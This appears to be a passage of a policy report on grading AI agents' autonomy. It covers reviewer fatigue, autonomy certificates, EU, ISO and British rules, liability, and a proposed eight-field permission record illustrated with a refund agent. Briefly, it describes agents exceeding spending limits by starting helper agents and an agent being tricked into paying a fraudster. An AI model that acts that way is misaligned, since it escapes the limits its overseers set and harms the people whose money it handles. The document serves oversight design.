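Their argument starts from a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that automation takes away operators' practice and then leaves them with the hardest cases. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris described how people who only monitor a system lose track of what it is doing and perform badly when they have to take over. More recent work suggests that this applies to AI. Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors who perform colonoscopies may lose skill after working with AI. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers supervising coding agents took shortcuts,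 such as relying on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Approval rates could then rise without the work improving, and they would be even less useful as evidence.

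The evidence for this is uneven. Anthropic's test supports a decline within a single session, but much of the research on lasting loss of skill concerns other kinds of work, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Anthropic's February study also found that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than new ones, so practice may improve some kinds of supervision. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent's supervisor has to follow a many-step plan as it unfolds. That difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but they may still adapt.

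They propose remedies of six kinds:

- **Friction:** reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's.
- **Better-designed decisions:** reviewers see related actions together, and software does the checks that need no judgement.
- **Monitoring:** the organisation tracks review times and plants errors.
- **Training:** staff regularly do the work without AI, so that they keep the skill to judge it.
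- **Scheduling:** reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- **Role design:** the reviewer is somebody who doesn't benefit when the agent's work goes through.

A rota, a separate reviewing team and a record of planted errors are much easier for an outsider to check than attention, which leaves no evidence. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once it becomes a target. If a bank's tier depends on review times, its staff can leave each request on the screen for 30 seconds before they click. Planted errors are harder to cheat, as long as staff don't learn to recognise them. Airports have long used a similar method, in which software adds images of threats to baggage X-rays to test whether screeners notice them.

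Anthropic responded to poor human review by removing most of it, though it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An automated check may well be safer than a bored reviewer, but the agent is still acting with less human involvement, and its level should reflect that even if the risk has fallen.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the non-profit METR, certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before dealing with that agent.

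To get a certificate, a developer hands over a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on the safety cases that engineers write to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The autonomy case has to show that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. For a Level 3 agent, the developer might show that it consults its user before it settles on a plan, and that it stops if the user doesn't answer. The outside body then runs private tests. If the agent passes, the developer gets the certificate. If it fails, they have to revise the agent or the case.

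The certificate lapses when the agent's model, instructions, tools or environment change. The developer then has to apply again, though Feng and colleagues suggest a quicker procedure for minor updates.

This would suit an agent that seldom changes, but many agents change often. If a developer updates an agent every two weeks and each assessment takes three weeks, the current version will never have a certificate. It may also be hard to say which updates are minor. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The agent's tools could stay the same, but most new sessions on those plans would no longer ask a person to approve each action. Users who had set their own default kept it, so two customers with the same version could have different levels. The level can also change during a session, because if the check blocks three actions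 in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Customers' settings are a more serious problem than updates. If customers can switch approvals off, a certificate for the highest possible level has to cover use without approvals. Most configurable products would then get Level 4 or 5, including those whose customers supervise them closely. A developer could get a lower certificate by locking the settings, but would lose customers who have good reasons to change them. *Agent Reliability Profiles* avoids this problem by assessing each deployment instead of the product. The deployer has to keep the profile up to date, since a new model, a new tool or a weaker control can void it. Assessing each deployment is more accurate but a lot more work, especially at a bank where thousands of employees build their own agents.

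For such banks, the draft proposes assessing the platform on which employees build the agents. The platform's owner sets a ceiling on autonomy that software enforces, and an assessor tries to break it. If even one agent gets past it, the ceiling has failed and the profile of every agent on the platform becomes void. A certificate could work the same way for products sold to the public, if it covered only limits the customer can't remove. It could assure the insurer that the payments agent always waits for a click, but the insurer would still need the company's logs and some planted errors to find out whether the clerk reads the payment before clicking.

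## What do laws and standards bodies use today?

Neither European nor British law has numbered levels of autonomy for AI agents. An international standard contains a general scale, but few people who work on agents use it. An insurer can write its own conditions about approvals into a policy, but a government that wants to impose such conditions on everyone needs definitions that hold up in court.

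### The EU AI Act

The first definition in the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, describes an AI system as one designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy", but the Act never lists the levels. A recital, which is a note before the articles, explains the phrase as some degree of independence from human involvement. The definition therefore helps to separate AI from other software but doesn't distinguish between agents. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 exclude only systems that work entirely under manual human control, so a spam filter and the online shop's coding agent both qualify.

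Article 14 also mentions autonomy. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A hiring agent that rejects candidates by itself presumably needs stronger oversight than one that only ranks them, but the Act leaves companies to work out how much stronger.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule sets the human role directly, so nobody has to assign the system an autonomy level first.

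The Act also lets the Commission consider a general-purpose model's level of autonomy when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk, although much of an agent's autonomy depends on its deployer.

None of these provisions mentions agents by name. In its 2025 policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, the European think tank Interface expected the rules for general-purpose models to cover agents at least partly, and suggested that the law might need updates specific to agents.

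### ISO's general scale

ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published a general scale in July 2022. It appears in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), known as ISO/IEC 22989, and in slightly simpler words its levels are:

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The operator fully controls the system |
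| 1 | Assistance | The system assists an operator |
| 2 | Partial automation | Some sub-functions are fully automatic, but an external agent controls the system |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The system does a specific job on a sustained basis, and an external agent is ready to take over |
| 4 | High automation | The system does parts of its mission without external intervention |
| 5 | Full automation | The system does its entire mission without external intervention |
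| 6 | Autonomy | The system can change its goals or its intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight |

Formally, this scale is already close to universal. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC (2022) lists identical national editions in Japan, Australia, Brazil, India and other countries, and the document became a European standard in 2023.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines "autonomy" much more strictly than the AI Act does. It classes all systems at Levels 0 to 5 as "heteronomous", meaning that they operate under some outside constraint. An agent that runs a company's invoicing for a month with no help, towards a goal that its owner set, is at Level 5 but has no autonomy in ISO's sense. Under the AI Act, a spam filter has some autonomy. A European company could easily have to deal with both documents, although the ISO standard is voluntary.

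Even documents that cite ISO/IEC 22989 tend to get their autonomy levels elsewhere. *Autonomy*, a guide from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, takes a definition of human-machine teaming from the standard but builds its own six levels on SAE's. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for people writing standards for general-purpose AI, quotes ISO's definition of autonomy but adopts a different six-level scheme. That scheme runs from "deterministic" systems to "autopoietic" ones, which can modify or copy themselves. Its second level covers systems that are predictable but opaque, and all higher levels cover systems that are unpredictable but transparent. The scheme therefore has no level for most agents built on language models, because they are usually both unpredictable and opaque.

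The wording of the ISO levels probably explains some of this neglect. The shop's coding agent does parts of its mission without intervention, which suggests Level 4, but an engineer is also ready to take over, which suggests Level 3. The levels don't mention approval, although most scales for agents depend on who approves what. An agent that asks before every action and one that asks only before large payments could both be doing "parts of their mission" alone. An agent investigating why sales fell chooses its own intermediate goals, and the definition of the top level leaves open whether that counts as changing its goals.

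A better explanation is that the standard is meant to supply vocabulary for other standards and for communication between organisations, so no company has to choose a level from the table or keep to it. ALFUS, the US framework for unmanned vehicles, had the same weakness. ISO and IEC also published the table four months before ChatGPT appeared, when few companies had an AI agent to classify.

### Standards for taking back control

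ISO and IEC have also worked on the narrower problem of whether someone outside a system can take control of it when necessary. Their *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) tells designers to decide in advance where control can pass between an AI system and a person. The transfer should be reasonably quick and simple, and should interrupt both sides as little as possible. Designers then have to test that the transfer works.

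An autonomy level doesn't show how easily a person can take over from an agent. Two payments agents could give a clerk the same role, letting the clerk step in at any time, but one might pause between payments while the other leaves the clerk to work out which of 300 transfers have already gone through.

Another ISO/IEC document, republished in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), lists the level of automation and control as one risk factor. Others include how well people can explain the system's behaviour, how complex its surroundings are, and how mature the technology is. ISO's 2022 vocabulary for autonomous ships also moves away from a single scale by relating degrees of automation to separate degrees of human control.

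Some assessors do use levels as part of a wider review. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, has four:

- the application only assists, and can't start further actions until a user confirms them
- it acts semi-autonomously but can't complete any task without a person
- it normally completes tasks alone, and people step in after errors or unexpected events
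- it works alone in all conditions, and people decide only whether to use it and perhaps how to set it up

The assessor also checks whether the developer has specified how people and the application share the work. The level is a starting point for these checks and doesn't determine whether the application passes.

### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, comes closer than the EU to grading agents. Its voluntary framework for agentic AI describes four arrangements: the agent proposes and a person operates; the two collaborate; the agent operates and a person approves critical steps; or the agent operates and a person observes. These resemble the user roles in Feng and colleagues' scale, which also includes a consultant. IMDA doesn't number the arrangements or attach legal duties to them. It treats autonomy as one of several factors in an agent's risk, along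 with others such as the data the agent can reach and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

Singapore also hosted an international meeting on AI safety in May 2026. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from American and Chinese AI companies, helped to produce the resulting report on research priorities. A companion report gives ten principles for managing the risks of agents:

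- least privilege, which means giving an agent no more access than its job requires
- traceable identity
- auditability
- validated deployment
- adversarial resilience
- multi-agent stability
- runtime assurance
- interruptibility
- legibility
- human oversight

The ten principles don't include a level of autonomy. Companies and governments may find it easier to agree that people should be able to interrupt an agent than to agree on how autonomous it is, since interruption doesn't require ranking agents. Some of the principles already have tools that work across companies, but the principles for groups of agents still depend on open research questions.

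In the United States, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It initially planned to work on industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also asked for comments on a concept paper, an early proposal about how an agent should prove who it is and what it may do. This work doesn't grade autonomy, but it could make an agent's autonomy level easier to check. If a bank's systems could identify a payments agent and read its permissions, an auditor wouldn't have to rely on the bank's description of them.

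### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has attached legal duties to automation without using SAE's level numbers. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. This puts the legal line roughly between SAE's Levels 2 and 3, but a company can't qualify a vehicle just by declaring it Level 3. The government has to authorise the vehicle as able to travel autonomously, safely and legally, and the authorisation covers particular features.

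Authorised features come in two kinds. With a "user-in-charge" feature, a person is in a position to drive but isn't responsible for how the car drives while the feature is on. According to Interface, if the car speeds or runs a red light, the "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible. The user-in-charge still has other duties, such as making sure passengers wear seatbelts. The car can also issue a "transition demand", which gives the user a set time to take over. When that time is up, the user is responsible for the driving again.

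With a "no-user-in-charge" feature, nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive. The authorised entity again has to make sure the vehicle drives safely and legally, and a licensed operator oversees the journey.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If a car causes an injury while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim promptly and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove whether the sensor, the software or the last update caused the crash.

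The 2024 Act has one test for self-driving and two kinds of feature, and most of the duties follow from the authorisation, so Interface's description of both Acts as using levels of autonomy is only loosely true. A shared vocabulary for cars has not led countries to the same rules on blame either. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) compares three separate models of criminal liability, from Singapore, France and the UK.

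### Liability for AI agents

The workshop paper *Levels of Autonomy* (Soder and colleagues, 2024) first applied the British approach to AI agents. The Interface brief develops that proposal.

Suppose an agent orders 4,000 office chairs instead of 40, and the supplier sues for the cost of making them. The cause could be the underlying model, the harness, the settings or an ambiguous instruction. To win a negligence claim, the supplier normally has to identify the harm, show who was responsible, and prove that reasonable care would have prevented it. The last two steps could be very difficult when several companies are involved and the software behaves unpredictably. Interface would group the companies that build the model, the harness and similar parts as "developers", and often hold them jointly responsible.

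The proposal has five levels, based on how broad the agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach. The levels also help show where strict liability might be suitable. Under strict liability, a party pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution, as a dog's owner may have to when the dog bites someone.

| Level | Who would mainly be liable | Strict liability for developers? |
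|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The user | Unlikely |
| 3 | The user, or a mixture of user and developers | Unlikely |
| 4 | Increasingly the developers | Perhaps, depending on the agent's built-in checks |
| 5 | The developers, though the user still has some duty of care | Possibly |

The brief describes responsibility at Level 3 in two ways. According to the summary, responsibility starts to move to developers at Levels 3 and 4, but in the detailed discussion users are still "in charge" at Level 3. Many current agents would probably be near this level, so a court would need this ambiguity resolved before it could rely on the scale.

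It is also unclear how the proposal would treat deployers. If a HubSpot customer turns off the default approvals, the agent's level rises and liability starts to move towards HubSpot, even though the customer made the decision. Interface counts anyone who shapes what the agent can do as a developer. That might include this customer, but the customer would then be both user and developer.

Interface recognises a related danger at the top of the scale. If less control always meant less liability, people could hand risky work to a Level 5 agent so that somebody else would pay for its mistakes. Interface therefore wants users to keep a duty to choose and deploy agents carefully. This makes sense, but it means the level alone doesn't determine who is liable.

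The largest difference from cars is that no public authority authorises agents. A British driver who switches on an authorised feature can rely on the government's judgement that it drives safely. A company that buys a Level 5 agent has only the developer's documents and whatever tests it can run itself. Interface accepts this difference and concedes that there was little evidence from Britain to learn from. In April 2025 the Act was a year old and no vehicles were operating under it. The government later said it aimed to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

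### Should legal duties depend on a level?

The main advantage of a legal threshold is that people would know their duties in advance. At present, a court hearing a negligence case has to decide what a reasonable person would have done with an AI agent, and it has little established practice to guide it. If the law placed the payments agent at Level 4 and set out the duties at that level, its owner could budget for them and an insurer could price the risk. But this works only if people can also predict an agent's level, and the same coding agent can be anywhere from Level 1 to Level 4 depending on which published scale is used. A statute would need a single set of definitions, illustrated with many examples.

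Autonomy levels could also keep duties in proportion, since they reflect how a company deploys its agent. Interface compares them with two other ways of deciding which AI systems need strict rules. One uses a model's capabilities or training compute, but two companies can deploy the same model with very different supervision. The other uses the system's purpose, which is hard to apply to a general agent that might screen job applicants and then book flights.

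But a threshold based only on human involvement would cover the harmless calculator agent and miss the finance assistant. Interface avoids some of this by including an agent's tools in its levels, but that brings back the problem of combining several measures in one number. The AI Act instead directs companies to consider autonomy alongside risk and context. This approach is less likely to overregulate the calculator agent, but its results are much harder to predict.

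Companies would also have reasons to aim for a low level, as Koopman's Level 2 loophole illustrates for cars. Suppose the duties above a threshold cost a company $300,000 a year, and a clerk who keeps the agent below it by approving every action costs $50,000. The company saves $250,000 by hiring the clerk, even if the clerk approves actions without reading them. Interface's proposal would give the developer another reason to add an approval button, because the user is mainly liable at the lower levels. A user who clicks through hundreds of requests could then be blamed for errors they had little chance of catching. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

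Interface describes the same incentive as an advantage. If Level 5 brought heavier liability, developers might prefer to build agents with real controls, such as approval for large transactions. Both effects seem likely, and which is stronger depends on whether the law accepts a nominal human role.

The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. European data protection authorities have said that token human involvement isn't enough to escape this rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores went to banks that made the final decisions. The court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it, so a bank employee's signature doesn't necessarily take the score outside the rule.

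Under British takeover rules, the government must be notified of certain purchases of robotics companies. *Advanced robotics*, a schedule to the regulations, counts a robot as autonomous if it is capable of acting independently of human control, even if a person can also operate it remotely. This makes the definition hard to avoid, but it would be far too broad for agents, because it would treat a closely supervised agent like an unsupervised one whenever both were able to work alone. A liability rule would have to take into account how people actually supervised the agent, so it would probably have to rely on logs or on something like the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose.

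The remaining objection is that legal definitions go out of date. A developer can change how much supervision an agent gets by default in an afternoon, but a new law can take years to pass. One answer is to make the details easier to change than the rest of the law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model can pose systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can change that figure without a new Act. A law on agents could let a regulator update its definitions of autonomy levels in the same way.

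A law could also refer to a standard, as many technical regulations do. If it names a particular edition, the reference can become outdated, as in the draft ISO standard that still cites the 2016 version of J3016. If it refers to whichever edition is current, a committee of engineers can change people's legal duties by revising a definition.

Definitions based on human roles should last longer than those based on technology, because whether a person is watching and ready to intervene doesn't depend on a car's sensors or an agent's underlying model. But these definitions still need to specify that the supervisor is a person. ISO/IEC 22989 refers to an "external agent", which can be another machine, so a company that replaced its human reviewers with an AI model could argue that its agent's autonomy level hadn't changed.

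## What would a usable common scale have to record?

A common scale would need to settle many points before a contract or a law could rely on it, including whether the "supervisor" has to be a person. A single number can't settle them all, because agents have no natural order. The practical alternative is a profile, a short record with several separate entries, each with a shared definition. Some designs from 2026 come close.

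### Four tests

A scale for many organisations to share should pass four tests:

- Different reviewers who look at the same agent give the same answers.
- The definitions still make sense after new models arrive.
- People who aren't engineers can apply them.
- An organisation can attach its own policy without changing the definitions.

Zheng and colleagues set similar aims for ExxonMobil's scale: rigour, stability and usability. None of these aims is equivalent to the test on local policy.

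The evidence on whether reviewers agree is mixed. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use an agent for a data-science task, and two reviewers placed each session on a five-level scale of delegation. The reviewers chose the same level only half the time, though they were never more than one level apart. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers would accept, reported much higher agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.94 for sorting developers' written answers into five levels.

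These results are closer than they look, because weighted kappa forgives near misses. The version in *You Shall Not Pass!* compares the average squared distance between two raters with the distance that chance would produce. If Ma's sessions were spread evenly over the five levels, the coders' average would be 0.5 and the chance figure would be 4, so their weighted kappa would be:

1 − (0.5 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.88

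Reviewers who rate an agent one level apart may still disagree about something serious, such as whether a person approves a payment. Anyone who tests a common scale should therefore report exact agreement as well as agreement within one level, and count disagreements about approval separately.

Reviewers also need to work from the same evidence. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to grade how well 30 public agents were engineered. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 stayed the same when the evidence changed. The grades measured engineering rather than autonomy, but two reviewers could easily disagree about autonomy too if one read an agent's settings and the other read its approval logs. Each entry should therefore list the settings, logs or documents it is based on.

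Zheng and colleagues advise keeping definitions stable by basing them on behaviour people can observe from outside and on who has the authority to decide. Such definitions are also easier for non-engineers to use. A payments clerk may not know whether an agent "orchestrates tools" but will usually know who can stop a refund, and until when.

A common scale needs to record local policy separately because people disagree about what agents should be free to do. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three computer-science students to judge 156 short scenarios, such as an agent that permanently deletes a file while tidying a folder. Their agreement on whether the agent should act or hold back was only 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. But three AI models given a written policy to apply were at least 97 per cent accurate. The policy cases had clear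 answers and no people took part, so this is only indirect evidence about human reviewers. Still, applying a written rule seems much easier than agreeing on what the rule should be. The scale can define "a person approves" and leave each organisation to write down which payments need approval.

### Eight fields

A usable common scale would probably need at least eight fields, because two agents could match on any seven of them and still differ in a way that matters.

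The *human's role* covers what people do before, during and after an action, and it needs an entry for each kind of action. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) describes an agent that removes phishing emails from staff mailboxes. The agent can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion may destroy a legitimate message. If the record contained only the word "supervised", readers couldn't tell whether a person approves the reading, the deletions or both. Refusals also need an entry, because an agent may need approval for every payment it makes and still turn customers away without anyone reviewing the decision.

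The *operating envelope* sets out the tasks, data, systems and limits within which the other entries hold. If a record's only limit is "refunds up to $100", the agent could pay a $300 refund in three parts without asking anyone, or send out 5,000 wrong $100 refunds and lose $500,000. The envelope needs a limit on the total as well as on each action, and it should also list what is excluded. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* gives the example of an agent that sorts alerts about suspicious bank transactions. Its profile covers two patterns of money laundering and expressly excludes other patterns, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion.

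Two refund agents with the same limits can also have different *action spaces*. One can return money only to the card the customer used, while the other can pay any account number. A fraudster who tricks the second agent can collect the money. *Agent Reliability Profiles* calls for listing both permitted and prohibited actions and comparing them with the agent's real permissions. If a bank's policy limits an agent to reading records but the agent's password lets it change them, the profile has to show the conflict.

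*Reversibility* depends on where and when an action happens, so the name of a tool isn't enough to establish it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes, from those with no effect to those nobody can undo. In their tests, reopening a browser tab that an agent had closed brought back unsaved text from a simple box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text from a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. They also found that restoring a saved copy of a file erased any work a colleague had done since the copy was made. "Refunds are reversible" could mean that staff can cancel a refund with a click for half an hour, or that the shop can write to the customer and ask for the money back. The entry should record who can undo the action, how, until when, and what damage would remain.

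*Fallback* is what an agent does when something breaks, and it can differ between agents that otherwise behave identically. Suppose the payment system goes down halfway through a refund. One agent marks the refund as unfinished and passes it to a person. Another keeps trying without checking whether the first attempt went through, and pays twice. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, treat "keep trying" as a decision somebody must make deliberately. They want organisations to set a maximum number of attempts, a deadline and a level of uncertainty at which the agent must stop. In their example of an agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge, one stopping condition is two hours without an answer about missing records.

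An agent with *authority to start other agents* can use them to exceed the limits in the rest of the record. If an agent may pay out $2,000 a day and starts ten helpers with the same limit, the helpers could together pay out $20,000 a day. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent pass on only the permissions a helper needs for its part of the job. The entry should give the number of helpers, what each may do, and whether they share the original agent's limits or each have their own.

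The record also needs to name the person *who answers for the agent*. This person has to respond when something goes wrong, but isn't necessarily legally liable. If nobody is named, the customer service team that chose the refund limit and the IT team that runs the software could each expect the other to deal with a run of wrong payments.

Finally, the record has to show *when the grant expires*. Otherwise a shop that raises its agent's refund limit for the Christmas rush may still have the higher limit three years later. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership of an agent from the agent's permission to act, which lasts for a set time unless the owner withdraws it early. Events, as well as dates, should end a grant. A new model, for example, should reopen the decision even though the definitions stay the same.

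The record has no field for capability. An organisation may consider capability when it decides what to permit, as ExxonMobil does, but the record only has to show what the organisation decided.

### Existing designs

Zeltser's matrix, published in August 2026, is a table with one row for each security workflow in which an AI system's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records the AI's autonomy, the person accountable for it, the point where a person can approve or roll back an action, the remaining risk, and what would reopen the decision. Zeltser wrote it for security teams but suggests using the same columns for agents that pay invoices or screen job applicants.

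In a summary for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser divides actions into five kinds (read, write, send, spend and delete) and gives each kind its own level:

- **Manual:** a person does all the work.
- **Advisory:** the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- **Supervised:** the AI performs the action after a person approves it.
- **Conditional:** the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions.
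- **Independent:** the AI acts alone and a person audits it afterwards.

The phishing agent could therefore be Independent for reading and Supervised for deleting. If the security team has it move messages to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them, it could do routine removals alone. The team might withdraw that freedom if the agent removed two legitimate messages in a quarter.

The TrustX tiers are instead meant to help decide how much scrutiny an agent needs. In Liu and colleagues' method, an assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, its reach, the reversibility of its actions and its control over other agents. The scores place the agent in one of three risk tiers. The table compares the two designs, and the profiles for financial firms, with the eight fields.

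| Field | Zeltser | Liu and colleagues (TrustX) | *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's role | Yes, for each kind of action | Yes, for the whole agent | Yes, as a tier |
| Operating envelope | Partly, by workflow | Partly, by industry, region and scope of decisions | Yes |
| Action space | Yes | Yes, as scores | Yes, with prohibited actions |
| Reversibility | Guides the level but has no column | One score for the whole agent | Yes, for each class of action |
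| Fallback | Partly, through rollback and safeguards | No | Yes |
| Starting other agents | No | Partly, as a score for control over them | Yes |
| Who answers for it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expiry | Date and events | Events only | Date and events |

Zeltser's matrix would need only small changes. A team could add a sixth kind of action, "start another agent," and a column for what happens when the AI has to stop.

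TrustX is further from a usable common scale because a score omits the fact behind it. A buyer can't tell from a 3 for reversibility which action is irreversible. The scoring rules are also blunt. Any 3 puts an agent in the top tier and a single 2 keeps it out of the bottom one, so the average score that Liu and colleagues also calculate can never change an agent's tier. None of their seven illustrative agents is in the bottom tier, not even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer.

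One of those illustrations also shows how easily people can apply a definition inconsistently. Liu and colleagues score the agent for transactions and commerce 1 for authority to act, which means that it can only read or advise. But the agent can make purchases and payments, and the rubric assigns a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. A 3 would move the agent from the middle tier to the top. Liu and colleagues describe the scores as illustrative and acknowledge that scoring is subjective, but a label that depends on such a judgement is hard to compare between companies.

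*Agent Reliability Profiles* has all eight fields and a good deal of evidence that the entries are true. Its main limitation for a universal scale is that it was drafted for finance, so experts in other industries would have to write their own operating conditions. It is also unclear how consistently reviewers would fill it in, which the draft lists as an open research question.

### One refund agent in three organisations

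Suppose an online shop, a bank and a public benefits office all use the same refund agent. The shop refunds customers for broken or missing goods, the bank refunds fees it charged by mistake, and the benefits office returns money it wrongly deducted from people's benefits. The amounts and time limits in these records are invented.

| Field | Online shop | Bank | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
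| **Human's role** | Agent pays up to $100 alone, and a person approves anything larger. Agent can refuse alone. A person checks a sample every Monday. | Agent pays up to $25 alone. A person approves anything larger and every refusal. | An official approves every payment and every refusal. |
| **Operating envelope** | Orders from the past 60 days. At most $500 per order and $2,000 a day. | Fees from the past 90 days on personal accounts. At most $250 per customer and $1,000 a day. No fraud claims. | Deductions from the past 12 months. At most $1,000 per case and $10,000 a day. No cases under appeal. |
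| **Action space** | Reads orders, pays the original card and sends standard emails. Cannot pay another account. | Reads fee records and credits the account that paid the fee. Cannot make transfers. | Reads benefit records and prepares payments and letters. Cannot change anyone's entitlement. |
| **Reversibility** | Staff can cancel a refund for 30 minutes. After that, the shop has to ask the customer for the money. | Staff can reverse a credit until the end of the day. After that, they need the customer's agreement. | Staff can stop a payment until that night. After that, recovery takes a formal notice and may cause hardship. |
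| **Fallback** | Agent leaves the refund pending. Customer service takes over within a day. | Agent leaves the refund pending. The fees team takes over within four hours. | Agent leaves the payment unsent. A caseworker takes over the next working day. |
| **Starting other agents** | One helper, which can look at photos of damaged goods but cannot pay. | None | None |
| **Who answers for it** | Head of customer service, by name | Head of personal accounts, by name | Director of payments, by name |
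| **Expiry** | Six months, a new model, or 20 wrong refunds in a month | Three months, or any change to the model or tools | Three months, a new model, or a change in the benefit rules |

All three organisations can use the same definitions. "Approves" could mean that a person sees the amount and the recipient, and that no money moves until that person accepts. "Takes over" could mean that a named team has the case and everything needed to finish it. An auditor who knows these definitions can read all three records.

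Each organisation sets its own limits, deadlines and exclusions. The agent would pay a $60 refund by itself at the shop but would need a person's approval at the bank or the benefits office. The shop may accept losing $60 occasionally if customers get their money quickly. The benefits office has more reason to be careful, because wrongly refusing a payment, or making one by mistake and later recovering it, could leave somebody short of rent.

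Reversibility depends mostly on the payment system, so an organisation can't simply choose the entry it would like, but it can change how reversible its transactions are. Reid and colleagues recommend agreed periods for cancelling transactions, and a person's approval before irreversible or high-value ones. If the shop held refunds for a day, its staff would have much more time to catch mistakes, but customers would wait longer.

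The separate entries also let an outsider work out things that a single level would hide. If the shop's agent went wrong just after the Monday check and nobody noticed until the next one, it could pay out at most 7 × $2,000 = $14,000, which is a figure an insurer could use. The TrustX tier would be much less helpful, because all three agents would probably be in the top tier. The shop's and the bank's agents execute payments, and the benefits office's agent handles regulated personal data.

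### Will people use the record properly?

A company with several hundred agents may produce several hundred records that nobody reads. Records can at least be shorter for agents that pose less risk, so the calculator agent's might fit in a few lines. Arora and colleagues want detailed safeguards for an agent in a hospital but only basic limits for low-risk software tools, and Zeltser tells security teams to start with two or three rows.

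Software can also do some of the reading if the records are in a form that computers can process, as *Agent Reliability Profiles* recommends. A program can then compare them with an agent's current settings. In one example, a supplier updates the model behind a bank's payments agent. The bank suspends the profile until the agent has passed new tests, and the committee in charge sees the suspension the same day.

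The record could have a short label for quick reference, much as SAE wants a driving level to be stated with its operational design domain. If the label included an overall number, people would probably quote the number and forget the rest, as they do with "Level 4" cars. A description in words would be better, such as "Pays refunds up to $100 on its own, up to $2,000 a day, until 30 June", with a link to the full record. This is less catchy than "Level 3", but a customer or a new employee could understand it without a chart.

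Lawmakers might not need an overall level either, since they could attach duties to individual fields. A law might require insurance for any agent that can send more than $1,000 without a person's approval. That rule would cover a powerful payments agent but not the calculator agent, and no one would have to decide which is more autonomous. The law would still need a strict definition of approval.

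Firms may also fill in the same field differently, which is a harder problem. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility classes for 536 tools, and one of them reviewed a sample with help from an AI model. Of the 148 ratings from that review, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 were higher. The review wasn't an independent test, and it doesn't show which ratings were right. But a definition could have settled some of the differences, for example by stating who has to be able to undo an action and whether it still counts as reversible once an outsider has seen the result.

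Worked examples can settle many such questions in advance. A common scale could come with a few dozen short cases and their correct entries, including awkward ones:

- A person approves 40 refunds with one click. This counts as approval only if the person can see and reject each refund.
- A refund goes out after ten minutes unless somebody objects. This is a chance to veto, not approval.
- Another AI model approves the refund. No person has approved it.

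The cases should include pairs that differ in a single fact, because reviewers can agree for the wrong reasons. Pochampally showed this with a crude rule that mostly looked for risky words. The rule matched the students' majority answer more often than eight of the ten AI models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of 48 pairs that differed in one important fact. A reviewer who marks every payment as irreversible could also agree with colleagues most of the time. Two refund agents that are identical except that one has a 30-minute cancellation period would expose the mistake, since only the reversibility entry should change.

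*Agent Reliability Profiles* describes a plan to have different reviewers classify the same example deployments. The test will succeed if two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. If they can't, the vocabulary may not be usable as written.

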